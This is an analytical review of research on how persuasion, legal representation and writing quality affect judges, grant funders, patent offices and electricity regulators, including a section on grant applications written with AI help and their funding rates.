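Some groups of judges showed no sign of being swayed. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials, for example, ruled for the 19-year-old 74% of the time and for the accountant 76% of the time. Expertise does not seem to explain this, because New York City's criminal court judges, also specialists, had the widest gap of any group, at 38% and 81%. Bankruptcy judges were swayed on a task they do constantly, and in the visa case experienced judges were swayed about as much as new ones. There were also only 36 Canadian specialists, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on the gap between their two rates is 28 points either way.

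Sixty Ohio appellate judges read a version of the strip-search case in which the plaintiff was either an armed robber or a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest. They ruled for the robber slightly more often than for the nun, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and some judges may have disliked the nun's politics.

New York administrative law judges treated the heroin and marijuana users alike. The researchers then made the heroin case worse for the other groups of judges by raising the value of the drugs from $4,000 to $15,000 and adding a list of contacts at a local high school. Those judges did treat the users differently. The first version may have been too mild to provoke a reaction, but strengthening a test until it works shows only that judges can be swayed, not how often they are in ordinary cases. Rachlinski and Wistrich acknowledge that research on judges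 probably concentrates too much on their failings.

Judges have also had mixed success in ignoring inadmissible evidence. An advocate can expose a judge to damaging material by asking for its admission, even if the judge refuses. In a 1994 experiment by Landsman and Rakos, which Guthrie describes, judges read a claim that a gasoline can had exploded because of a design defect. None of those who read only the basic facts held the manufacturer liable, compared with 25% of those who also read about a recall letter that they knew another judge had excluded. The same letter raised the figure among jurors from 9% to 27%, so the judges were no better at ignoring it.

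In another experiment, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Some judges heard a tape of him admitting to his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Of the 24 judges who ruled the tape confidential and therefore inadmissible, 29% found for the consultant, compared with 56% of the 45 judges who had not heard it. The judges who excluded the tape failed to disregard it as the rule required, though hearing it may have made their decisions more accurate.

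The same researchers found no such effect in criminal cases, where judges ignored an inadmissible confession and incriminating evidence from an illegal search. So judges can sometimes disregard what they have seen, but neither general training nor experience as a judge seems to explain when they can.

### Longer and more realistic tests

A short hypothetical may exaggerate the effect of a vivid detail, because judges have little else to think about. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, slightly altered, with briefs written for the experiment. The researchers varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the original decision differed by 45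 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

That is a huge effect, but with about 16 judges for each defendant, the margin of error is roughly 30 points either way. A larger experiment found nothing similar. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They registered their analysis plan in advance so that they could not pick the most striking result afterward. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the rulings, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

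The second experiment is more trustworthy because it was larger and registered in advance. Its margin of error is still about 25 points, so a 45-point effect is unlikely in that case, but an effect of 16 points, as in the visa experiment, remains possible. It also found almost no effect of the law itself, which is another sign that 61 judges, spread over eight versions of the case, are too few to detect moderate effects.

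Researchers can't easily substitute law students for judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite law schools on the same case. The judges' decisions followed sympathy for the defendant, while the students' followed the law. This suggests that findings about how students respond to legal argument may not apply to judges. The judges may be largely the same ones as in the 2016 experiment, so their result should not count as a replication.

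### Oral argument in the Supreme Court

Harry Blackmun, a US Supreme Court justice from 1970 to 1994, privately graded the lawyers who argued before him. Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006), in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*, compared his grades with the justices' votes. They conclude that a justice's chance of voting for a party "increases dramatically" when its lawyer argues better than the opposing lawyer (quoted in Washington Monthly). The grades were partly related to the lawyers' credentials and did not simply follow Blackmun's ideology. A follow-up used a random sample of 539 cases from his whole time on the Court (summarised in SCOTUSblog's *The Influence of Oral Arguments*).

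The 2006 study's result is hard to interpret because a strong case makes its lawyer look good. A lawyer with the law on their side has easy answers to hostile questions, and a justice who already agrees may think the argument is better. Good advocates may also choose better cases, and the study did not account for the quality of the written briefs. Using other justices' votes reduces the problem of Blackmun's personal bias but not the problem of case strength, since all nine justices saw the same case.

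In *More on the Persuasiveness of Oral Arguments* (The Monkey Cage, 2012), the political scientist Jeffrey Lax identified a possible error in the opposite direction. If an argument persuaded Blackmun, he may have given it a higher grade than it deserved. The grades would then exaggerate the differences in quality between lawyers, and the effect of each step in quality would look smaller than it is. But this matters only if the arguments had an effect, which the grades alone cannot establish. The grades are good evidence that justices tend to agree with the lawyer who performs better, but much weaker evidence that the performance changes their minds.

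### Better briefs and more experienced lawyers

Feldman (2016), in *Counting on Quality*, tested whether the quality of a brief matters in the Supreme Court and concluded that it does. Many lawyers and scholars doubt that it matters much, because they think the facts are clear by the time a case reaches the Court and experts write the briefs. On his blog, Empirical SCOTUS (2016), Feldman suggested that good briefs are easier to read, so the justices and their clerks spend more time on them.

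His later work with the political scientist Pamela Corley, however, suggested that the quality of the writing, as distinct from the substance of the arguments or the overall quality of the representation, may matter less than people had thought, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Austin Lawyer's *Readability of Briefs* describes two studies of readability that reached different conclusions. One of them scored nearly every brief submitted to the Supreme Court from 1969 to 2004.

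Readability is a crude measure of the quality of advocacy. The Flesch Reading Ease scale, which the study used, measures only the length of words and sentences, so a clear account of a technical subject may score worse than a muddled account of a simple one. A strong case may also be easier to explain in plain words, and a party that can afford a good writer can probably afford good research. Readable briefs could therefore win more often even if no justice cared about style, and a weak link between readability and winning could arise only because the scale misses what makes a brief persuasive.

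Experience is a broader measure, since it covers the choice of arguments as well as their wording. In *Human Capital in Court*, Nelson and Epstein (2022) found that experienced Supreme Court lawyers get better outcomes than they would have got as novices. They had to estimate the novice outcomes from other cases, because nobody can observe how an expert would have done in the same case as a beginner. *How Much Does Attorney Experience Matter at SCOTUS?*, a news article on their study, gives the benefit as a 14% greater likelihood of winning. That equals 0.28 in log-odds if it means a rise from 50% to 57%, or about 0.58 if it means a rise of 14 percentage points, to 64%.

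Either figure would be plausible compared with the effects of defence lawyers, but the Supreme Court does not assign its lawyers by rotation, so part of the advantage may come from specialists turning down weak cases. In *Academic highlight*, Nelson and Epstein quote Justice Clarence Thomas on the value of experience. He said that with his own money at stake he would "go with the .400 hitter", an exceptional batter in baseball. That is sensible advice for a client even if specialists owe part of their record to choosing stronger cases.

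### What judges say about lawyers

Posner and Yoon (2010), in *What Judges Think of the Quality of Legal Representation*, surveyed 666 federal and state judges in 2008. The judges reported significant differences in the quality of the two sides' lawyers in 20% to 40% of their criminal cases, and Posner and Yoon attributed many of these differences to the parties' resources. Federal judges rated public defenders about as highly as prosecutors, and prosecutors well above court-appointed lawyers. These ratings are consistent with public defenders getting better results than court-appointed lawyers in Philadelphia and San Francisco.

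The survey is weaker evidence about how the inequality affects decisions. Judges' answers suggested that they respond to it differently from juries, but in the gasoline can experiment judges and jurors reacted to forbidden evidence in much the same way. Judges may also be unaware of what moves them, or unwilling to admit it. In the international appeal, the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

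## How writing affects which grants are funded

Grant reviewers learn about a project almost entirely from the writing of the applicant, who both proposes the research and argues for it. Funders have limited budgets, so when good writing helps one application get funded, less money is left for the others.

### Edited and unedited papers

The cleanest evidence comes from research papers rather than grant applications. For *Writing Matters* (2023), Feld, Lines and Ross collected 30 papers from 22 economics doctoral students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent six hours in total on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. One reorganised the text, the other polished the sentences, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed.

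Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five original and five edited. No economist saw both versions of the same paper. None knew about the editing, and only six guessed that the study was about writing.

The economists rated the edited papers 0.20 SDs higher in overall quality. Their average stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points, from about 59% to 67%, or 0.36 in log-odds. For comparison, a paper's chance of getting past the editor's desk at one economics journal rose by 3.7 points if an author had once worked with the editor.

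A separate panel of 18 writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations (SDs) better written. The economists rated them 0.20 SDs better written, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. They may have mistaken some of the better writing for better research.

Feld, the only economist of the three researchers, confirmed that the students had kept the content the same, so better research cannot explain the higher ratings. The ratings may still have become more accurate, if clearer writing helped hurried economists see a paper's merits. The experiment cannot show whether this happened, because nobody knows how good the papers were.

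Editing had the clearest benefit for the 15 papers whose original versions the writing experts had rated lowest. It raised their judged quality by 0.29 SDs and their chance of conference acceptance by 11 points. For the other 15, the gains were 0.12 SDs and 6 points, and neither was statistically significant. Larger gains for the worse half make sense, since the editors had more to fix. But the difference between the two halves was small enough to be due to chance, so better-written papers may benefit from editing too.

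The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper. That is realistic for choosing conference papers, but a grant reviewer who studies an application for longer has more chance to see past clumsy prose. The economists' ratings also had no consequences.

Lines and Ross also worked for the company that did the editing, so they had an interest in the result. But they registered the study in advance and hid the editing from the judges, which left little room for bias. Armstrong found the opposite result in a 1980 experiment, where experts thought less of management papers with easier prose. But he rewrote only the conclusions of four papers, so the newer study is better evidence.

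### Promotional words in real applications

Studies of real applications have focused on words that promote the research. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted uses of 139 such words, including "unique", "revolutionary" and "groundbreaking", in the full text of funded and rejected applications. The sample included 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, 2,649 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and 561 to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields. The NIH and NSF applications all came from one university.

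A typical application had about one promotional word in every 100. At Novo Nordisk, applications with one more promotional word per 100 had 46% higher odds of being funded. That estimate adjusts for the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and past grants, and for the application's length, readability, requested amount, year and programme. The link also appeared in the American applications.

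Few applications differ by a whole promotional word per 100, so the association is weaker than the 46% figure suggests. An application one SD above average, or about 0.4 more promotional words per 100, had log-odds of funding about 0.15 higher, which would raise a 17% chance to 19%. That difference is about as large as the effect of having a defence lawyer one SD better in Las Vegas or Travis County.

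*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found similar results for medical research alone. One more promotional word per 100 was associated with 47% higher odds of funding in 9,096 Novo Nordisk applications and 51% higher odds in 2,439 NIH applications. Much of the team was the same and the data appear to overlap, so this does not independently confirm the earlier findings. Promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in funded Novo Nordisk applications and 0.98% in rejected ones, a raw difference of only about one word in a typical 2,800-word application.

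Promotional words may persuade reviewers, or they may be more common in applications that deserve funding. A scientist with the first dataset of its kind has good reason to call it "unprecedented". The list of promotional words also includes "rigorous", "reproducible" and "interdisciplinary", which can be plain descriptions of a project.

Peng and colleagues found some evidence that promotional words reflect merit. Applications with more of these words tended to cite more unusual combinations of earlier research, a common measure of novelty. When funded, they also led to papers in more prominent journals. But novelty by this measure did not predict funding at Novo Nordisk, so it cannot explain why promotional applications did better. The journal result is ambiguous because a scientist who is good at persuading grant reviewers may also be good at persuading journal editors.

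Peng and colleagues also replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique", and a language model rated the altered text as less positive. They present this as a possible explanation of the words' effect. The result is weak evidence about funding, because no grant reviewer read the altered applications. A direct test would give reviewers the same application with and without the promotional words, as Feld and colleagues did with edited papers.

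### Wording in anonymous review

When reviewers know who the applicant is, a confidently written proposal may win because the applicant is famous. Anonymous review largely removes that problem. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, studied 6,794 anonymous proposals that US researchers sent to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Each reviewer typically had more than 100 proposals to consider per round and could rate one gold and up to five others silver.

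Reviewers rated women's proposals lower than men's, by about 0.16 in log-odds, even though they did not know who had written them. Differences in wording explained more than half of the gap, while topic, publication record and persistence after rejection explained little of it. Women used more words specific to their topic, while men used more words that appeared across many topics, which reviewers tended to favour.

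Kolev and colleagues scored each proposal's wording by which of 500 words appeared in its title and description. Proposals that scored one standard deviation higher had roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times the odds of a better rating, depending on whether the score used general or topic-specific words. These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. The researchers identified favourable words from the same reviewers' ratings of the men's proposals, which made up about two thirds of the sample, so the score partly reflects chance patterns in those ratings. Many of the words, such as "bacteria", "brain" and "community", also describe the research itself, so reviewers may have preferred certain projects within a topic rather than certain wording.

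The wording that reviewers favoured did not predict better research afterward. Among researchers who won funding, those whose proposals made the most use of favoured general words later received fewer NIH grants. Kolev and colleagues suggest that broad claims may impress reviewers too easily.

But looking only at winners makes favoured wording seem a weaker sign of merit than it is. Proposals that won without it must usually have been strong in other ways, so plainly worded winners would tend to be especially good. The same problem affects a wider comparison that included highly rated proposals that were not funded. The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that reviewers rewarded wording that had little to do with merit.

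### How much reviewers disagree

Reviewers often give the same application very different scores. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?*. They estimated that differences between applications accounted for 18% to 29% of the variation in scores (the reliability of a single review). The rest came from the reviewers or from chance.

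Averaging the three to five reviews that applications typically received raised reliability only to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Stable differences between harsh and lenient reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Reviewers for other funders also often disagree. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Hesselberg and colleagues give the reliability of a single rating there as 0.26, and between 0.17 and 0.37 in an early study of the NSF. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* reports a field experiment at an academic conference, where reviewers judged every submission both with and without the authors' names. The two methods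 agreed on only 40% of the top submissions, even after averaging at least three reviews.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants generally agreed closely. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that some of the lowest agreement figures elsewhere come from studies of only the best applications, such as the top 18%. Reviewers agree more across the full range because it includes some clearly weak applications. But a funder that can support only one application in five has to make its hardest choices among the good ones.

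Presentation can matter more when reviewers disagree, because a small advantage counts for more when the differences they agree on between applications are small. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, the SD of these agreed differences is half the SD of individual scores (the square root of 0.25 is 0.5). The 0.20 SDs that economists added for editing would then equal 0.40 SDs of the agreed differences.

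Suppose four reviewers score each application, the funder supports the top 17%, and scores follow a normal distribution. Raising one application's scores by 0.20 standard deviations would increase its chance of funding from 17% to about 26%, if competing applications' scores stayed the same. With perfectly reliable reviewers, the same improvement would raise the chance to only about 23%.

Adding more reviewers would not solve this problem, because averaging their scores cancels out individual quirks but not a shared liking for good prose. That shared taste would even increase the measured reliability, since reviewers would agree about which applications they enjoyed reading. The reliability figures are therefore an upper limit on how closely scores reflect merit.

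The 26% figure is probably too high for real grants. It is based on the assumption that careful grant reviewers respond to editing as much as economists did when they spent less than five minutes on a paper. Peng and colleagues also found little or no relationship between an application's readability and funding, though readability formulas measure only a small part of what an editor improves.

### When polish becomes cheap

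Reviewers may be right to favor well-written applications. A researcher who takes care over an application may also take care over experiments, and a muddled plan is hard to describe clearly. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, which reveals quality because strong candidates can produce it with less effort than weak ones.

Suppose researchers are willing to spend up to 20 hours polishing an application to improve its chance of funding. A researcher with a clear plan needs 10 hours to polish it, while one with a muddled plan needs 40. Only the first will do the work, so reviewers can use polish to tell them apart. If an AI model reduces the work to one hour for each, both will do it, and reviewers will no longer be able to tell them apart by polish.

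How much reviewers lose when AI editing is cheap depends on what polish used to indicate. In the New Zealand experiment, most of the students were writing in a second language, and six hours of editing improved their ratings. If polish mostly reflects fluency in English or money for an editor, cheap AI editing removes an unfair disadvantage and should make decisions more accurate. If it mostly reflects clear thinking, reviewers lose a useful clue. None of these studies measured how much polish reflects each.

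A limited budget also protects funders in one respect, because the same applications would still win if AI made all of them equally more persuasive. Someone who approves every proposal above a fixed standard lacks that protection and would approve more bad ones.

### Applications written with AI

Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text, became widely available to applicants at the end of 2022. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 2021 to 2025. It covers about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH applications from two large American universities, including rejected ones, and the public summaries of about 131,000 funded projects.

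Applicants did not report whether they had used an LLM, so the researchers estimated it from the words in each application's abstract. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite thousands of abstracts from 2021, before LLMs were in wide use, and recorded how often each word appeared in the human and AI versions. They then treated every later abstract as a mixture of the two:

D = (1 − α)P + αQ

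Here D is the pattern of words in the abstract, P the pattern in human sentences, Q the pattern in LLM-modified sentences, and α the share of sentences that an LLM modified. The estimate for each abstract is the value of α that fits it best. These estimates rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of LLM use and one with estimates centred on 10% to 15%.

At NIH, applications with high LLM use (the 75th percentile) were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use (the 25th). This compares applications by the same investigator, so lasting differences in talent or reputation cannot explain the gap. The result is still a correlation, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may use LLMs more for safe, routine projects that NIH would have funded anyway.

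Another reason for caution about the NIH result is that comparing different investigators showed no detectable link between LLM use and funding. Weaker applicants may have used LLMs more, which would hide a real benefit. The analysis also counted a proposal again for each investigator and field, turning 1,783 NIH proposals into 5,632 observations, which probably makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

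Qian and colleagues found that an increase of one SD in LLM use was associated with an increase of 3.2 percentage points in the chance of funding at NIH. They found no detectable link at NSF, where the increase was 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. But the NSF sample was much smaller, and an effect as large as the one at NIH is quite possible there, so the data do not show that the two agencies differ.

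The table shows the main results on one scale. Only the first result comes from an experiment. The figures for promotional words assume a standard deviation of 0.4 words per 100, and the last row assumes a base rate of 20%, which is close to the NIH rate in the study by Qiu and colleagues.

| Reviewers | Comparison | Outcome | Base rate | Change | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists judging student papers | Edited instead of original | Stated chance of conference acceptance | 59% | +8.4 points | 0.36 |
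| Novo Nordisk Foundation | One SD more promotional words | Funding | 17% | +2 points | 0.15 |
| NIH, one university | One SD more promotional words | Funding | 20% | +3 points | 0.16 |
| NIH, two universities | High instead of low LLM use | Funding | 20% | +4 points | 0.23 |

Proposals with more LLM use were also less distinctive. Qian and colleagues measured distinctiveness with software that places texts with similar meanings close together, calculating how far each abstract was from those the same agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, going from low to high LLM use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points at NSF and 4 at NIH. Unpublished applications showed the same pattern.

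Having an LLM rewrite old abstracts barely changed their distinctiveness, so the difference seems to lie in the ideas as well as the phrasing. But the link was no longer statistically significant when the researchers estimated LLM use with Google's Gemini instead of GPT-3.5. They suggest this is because GPT-3.5 was closer to the models applicants used at the time.

There is little sign that NIH reviewers were funding empty proposals. NIH projects with high LLM use produced about 5% more papers than those with low use, though not a larger number of highly cited ones. These figures cover only the first year or two of each project and leave out rejected proposals, so they cannot show whether reviewers chose better or worse than before.

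The New Zealand editors shortened sentences and chose simpler words, whereas abstracts with more LLM use had longer words and sentences. Qian and colleagues cite a 2025 study in *Science* by Kusumegi and colleagues that found the same pattern in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. That study also linked the spread of LLMs to a sharp increase in the number of preprints. If grant applications multiply in the same way, reviewers will have less time for each one and may rely more on first impressions.

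Funders have responded mainly with rules for applicants. In July 2025, NIH announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. NSF holds researchers responsible for the accuracy and originality of their proposals and encourages them to disclose their use of AI. These rules address authorship and honesty, but an applicant with original ideas can disclose using an LLM and still benefit from its polish. Changing how reviewers work would address this advantage more directly. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured review forms, though they expect only modest improvements in agreement among reviewers.

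## How skilled representation affects regulators and patent examiners

Patent examiners, like grant reviewers, judge technical ideas largely from what applicants write about them. But they apply a legal standard (an invention must be new, useful and not obvious), and they can approve any number of applications. Companies often seek a patent on the same invention in several countries, with a different attorney in each, so researchers can compare how well the attorneys do with the same invention.

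### One invention, several attorneys

A patent attorney writes the application, including the claims, which define what the patent covers. Almost every American applicant then receives a preliminary rejection and has to answer it by arguing with the examiner or changing the claims. Attorneys also search for earlier inventions that could block the patent. According to *Do lawyers matter* (Andriosopoulos et al., 2022), they may recommend changes to the invention itself. A good attorney's record therefore reflects research and sound advice as well as persuasion.

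*Is the patent system a level playing field?* (de Rassenfosse, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) measures how much attorneys matter, using 1.26 million applications for about 462,000 inventions. The applications were filed between 2000 and 2006 with the patent offices of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China. Nearly all the attorneys worked in the same place as the office they dealt with, so a different firm usually represented an invention at each office.

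The researchers first divided the inventions at random into two halves, keeping all the applications for any one invention together. In one half they estimated

grant = firm + invention + error

where grant is 1 if the office granted the patent and 0 if it refused. The invention term absorbs whatever makes an invention easier or harder to patent everywhere. The firm term is the attorney firm's score, which is high if the firm's applications succeeded more often than other firms' applications for the same inventions.

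They then tested whether these scores predicted success in the other half of the inventions. Suppose the American and Japanese offices grant a patent and the European office refuses it. If good attorneys matter, the European firm should tend to have a lower score than the other two, after allowing for each office's overall strictness. Splitting the sample keeps a lucky grant from counting twice, once in the firm's score and again in the test. Mikdash and colleagues took the same precaution when they scored Texas defence lawyers.

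An attorney firm one standard deviation better raised the chance of a patent being granted by 7 percentage points, where the average grant rate was 87%. Among inventions that some offices granted and others refused, the gain was 12 points, and the average grant rate was 59%. Both gains are about 0.5 or 0.6 in log-odds, several times the 0.1 to 0.2 gain from a defence lawyer one standard deviation better.

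Hiring better firms for better inventions would not distort this comparison, because it compares each invention only with itself across patent offices. A company could still distort it by hiring its best firm, and fighting hardest, in the country where it most wants the patent. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found little sign of this. The typical applicant used only one firm at each office, and adjusting for differences between applicants left the estimate at 6.9 points. The true effect may be larger, because a firm's score could rest on only two applications, and random errors in the scores make firms appear to matter less than they do.

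### Attorneys against inventions

Comparing decisions on the same invention cannot show how much the invention itself matters, so de Rassenfosse and colleagues used the other offices' decisions to measure its quality. When they analysed the American decision, for example, they counted an invention as good if it did well in Europe, Japan, South Korea and China.

The table gives the change in the chance of a grant when either the attorney firm or the invention is one standard deviation better. The log-odds are rough conversions based on each office's average grant rate.

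| Patent office | Grant rate | Better attorney firm | Log-odds | Better invention | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93% | +3.6 points | 0.55 | +0.4 points | 0.06 |
| Europe | 82% | +5.1 points | 0.34 | +6.3 points | 0.42 |
| Japan | 77% | +3.9 points | 0.22 | +7.3 points | 0.41 |
| South Korea | 91% | +2.0 points | 0.24 | +5.1 points | 0.60 |
| China | 97% | +1.1 points | 0.38 | +1.2 points | 0.41 |

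Attorneys matter most in Europe when their effect is measured in percentage points, but most in the United States when it is measured in log-odds, because the US office refuses so few of these applications that 3.6 points is about half of all refusals. *Surprising Influence of Patent Attorneys over Invention Quality* (2023), a summary by de Rassenfosse's university, EPFL, reports that attorneys matter more than inventions "at least in some offices". The data support that only for the US office. In China the two matter about equally, and elsewhere the invention matters more.

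Poor measurement could explain the American result. The measure of an invention's quality rests on at most four decisions, while a firm's score may rest on thousands, and a noisy measure makes inventions appear to matter less. De Rassenfosse and colleagues reply that the measure is about equally noisy for every office, yet only the American office shows the reversal. They also repeated the American analysis assuming that three quarters of the variation in measured invention quality was error. The effect of the invention rose from 0.7 points to 3.1, still well below the attorney firm's 5.9. (These figures come from a simpler model than the one behind the table.) A rough extrapolation suggests the measure would have to be almost 90% noise for the two effects to be equal. A different measure of quality, based on how often later patents would be expected to cite the invention, gave 0.9 points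 for the invention and 3.6 for the firm.

These checks deal with random error but not with differences in law. If American law accepts kinds of invention that the other offices exclude, foreign decisions are a poor guide to merit in the United States, and the invention will seem to matter little there. *Low-quality patents in the eye of the beholder* (de Rassenfosse, 2019) reports that, of the patents from 2000 to 2005 that the US office granted and whose owners also applied to the other four offices, 25% were refused by at least one of them. Some of those refusals may reflect a mistake by the American examiner, but others may reflect a different law or a weaker attorney abroad. The finding that attorneys matter at the American office is therefore more secure than the finding that the invention hardly matters.

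Another problem is that grant rates in the main sample are high. The sample includes only inventions examined in at least three offices, and these inventions tend to be good and to have experienced attorneys. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect attorneys to matter more among ordinary applications, more of which are weak.

The number of patents granted also doesn't show how much each one covers. Examiners often make applicants add words to a claim, which usually narrows it. At the US office, the first claim grew by an average of 40 words before the patent was granted, but by about five fewer words when the attorney firm was one standard deviation better. Better firms therefore seem to win broader patents as well as more of them. This counts against the idea that they succeed mainly by persuading clients to give up excessive claims, though claims that were drafted carefully at the start would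 also need fewer added words.

### Whether good drafting is part of the merits

Better drafting can make an application more deserving. The public gets a description of the invention in return for the inventor's temporary monopoly, so a clear description has value. An attorney who finds the relevant earlier inventions and limits the claims accordingly also helps the examiner reach the right answer. The comparison across countries can't separate the effects of this work from those of skill in arguing with examiners.

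Connections may also explain some of the effect. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), cited by de Rassenfosse and colleagues, found that American examiners grant significantly more patents to firms that later hire them. When de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared applications that went to the same American examiner, the effect of a better firm fell from 6.3 points to 4.1, although the sample was also smaller. Part of a firm's advantage may come from the examiners or technical specialities it deals with.

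Better firms did not have better inventions in this sample (the correlation was -0.05), so an examiner would have little reason to treat a good attorney as a sign of a good invention. But noise in the two measures could hide a modest link. In the 2021 paper, the researchers declined to say whether attorneys' influence makes society worse off. The published version, *Is the Patent System an Even Playing Field?* (2023), suggests that the system favours inventors with access to influential attorneys over those with better ideas.

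De Rassenfosse has called for all inventors to have access to high-quality representation. That would be fairer to inventors who cannot afford a good firm. But patent offices do not grant a fixed number of patents, so giving every applicant a better attorney could also produce more patents on weak inventions.

### Software and chemistry

Attorneys probably have less influence in fields where knowledge is well codified, because earlier inventions are easy to find and compare. An examiner can look up the structure of a new chemical compound, for example, but the boundaries of a software invention are harder to define, which leaves more room for argument.

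The American evidence fits this expectation only in part. The effect of having a better attorney firm was 1.8 percentage points per SD larger in information and communications technology than in other fields. The extra effect for software was 2.9 points, but it fell to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between applicants. Chemistry and pharmaceuticals showed no detectable difference from other fields. Attorneys seem to matter more in computing, as defence lawyers did in Texas when the charge was hard to prove, but the data do not show that they matter less in chemistry.

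De Rassenfosse and colleagues also report that attorneys matter more for weak inventions. A good attorney does change the most decisions there, but this does not show that examiners are easier to persuade when an invention is weak. The estimate comes from a log-odds model, which produces this pattern whenever strong inventions are already almost certain to get a patent.

### Expert witnesses in electricity hearings

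A patent applicant needs to convince only the examiner, but an electricity company asking to raise its prices often faces organised opponents. American states regulate local electricity monopolies through commissions, which decide which costs a company may pass on to customers and what return its shareholders may earn. The law sets no formula for that return, so the company and its opponents bring expert witnesses to argue about it.

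*The Determination of the Allowed Rate of Return* (Joskow, 1972), an early study of New York's regulators, found that the return they allowed a company depended partly on the size and reasonableness of its request, on whether it supported the request with testimony about its cost of capital, and on whether an opponent gave conflicting testimony. Joskow took this as a sign that the commission was using the information it received consistently, which would mean that testimony can influence a decision without misleading anyone.

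A case from Illinois shows how an opposing expert can affect a regulator's decision. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison asked for another $337 million a year and a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a substantially lower return. The commission praised the approach but did not adopt the expert's figure. It allowed 10.045%, while its own staff had recommended 10.19%. Because the staff already favoured a large cut, the clearest sign of the expert's influence is the further cut of 0.145 points, though the expert may have influenced the staff too.

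Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) looked for this effect across the country in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have set up publicly funded offices to argue for consumers in these hearings. The researchers analysed 1,349 reviews of electricity prices from 1980 to 2007 and estimated that commissions in states with an advocate allowed returns 0.45 percentage points lower than in states without one (the average return was 13.5%). That came to $7.9 million a year for the average company in 2007, or 3.7% of its operating income, and saved a typical household about $6 a year.

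Companies also asked for fewer increases when they expected opposition. On average, a company had a 28% chance of going through a review in any given year, and it was 14 percentage points less likely to go through one if its state had an advocate. The requests that were reviewed may therefore have been unusually strong, and the 0.45 figure includes a correction for this.

The timing of the new offices makes the estimate less certain. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between states, so their estimate depends on states that created an advocate during the study period. Sixteen did so after 1980, twelve of them between 1981 and 1984, shortly before allowed returns began a long nationwide decline. The analysis adjusted for falling interest rates, but any other cause of the decline could be mistaken for an effect of the advocates.

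A second method gave a larger estimate, 0.83 points. It used the presence of a state ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, to predict which states would have a consumer advocate. Fremeth and colleagues chose this method partly because there is probably more sympathy for consumers in states with ombudsmen. But that sympathy could also lead commissioners to allow lower returns, so the second estimate may be no more reliable than the first.

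Even a precise estimate would measure the value of having an advocate, not of having a more skilful one. A typical advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million a year. It could see all the evidence the company filed and could appeal to the courts if the commission ignored its arguments. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that advocates also consider working groups, legislative hearings and press conferences essential, so some of their influence may come from outside the commission's hearings.

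Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2016), in *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments*, argue that firms invest more in building their own support when they face more opposition in hearings. The measured effect of an advocate includes this response, so it could understate how much the advocate's arguments would achieve if the firm did nothing.

### Disability claims

American disability hearings seem to show a much larger benefit from representation. *Social Security Disability*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), analysed about 3.3 million decisions by administrative law judges from 2007 to 2015. The claimants were appealing earlier denials. Those with a representative had 2.9 times the odds of winning benefits (about 1.06 in log-odds), enough to turn a 40% chance into a 66% chance.

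GAO did not attribute this to representation, because its data did not record how severe each person's disability was. Representatives get paid only if the claimant wins, so they have reason to turn away weak claims. They may also improve the evidence rather than the argument, for example by obtaining missing medical records.

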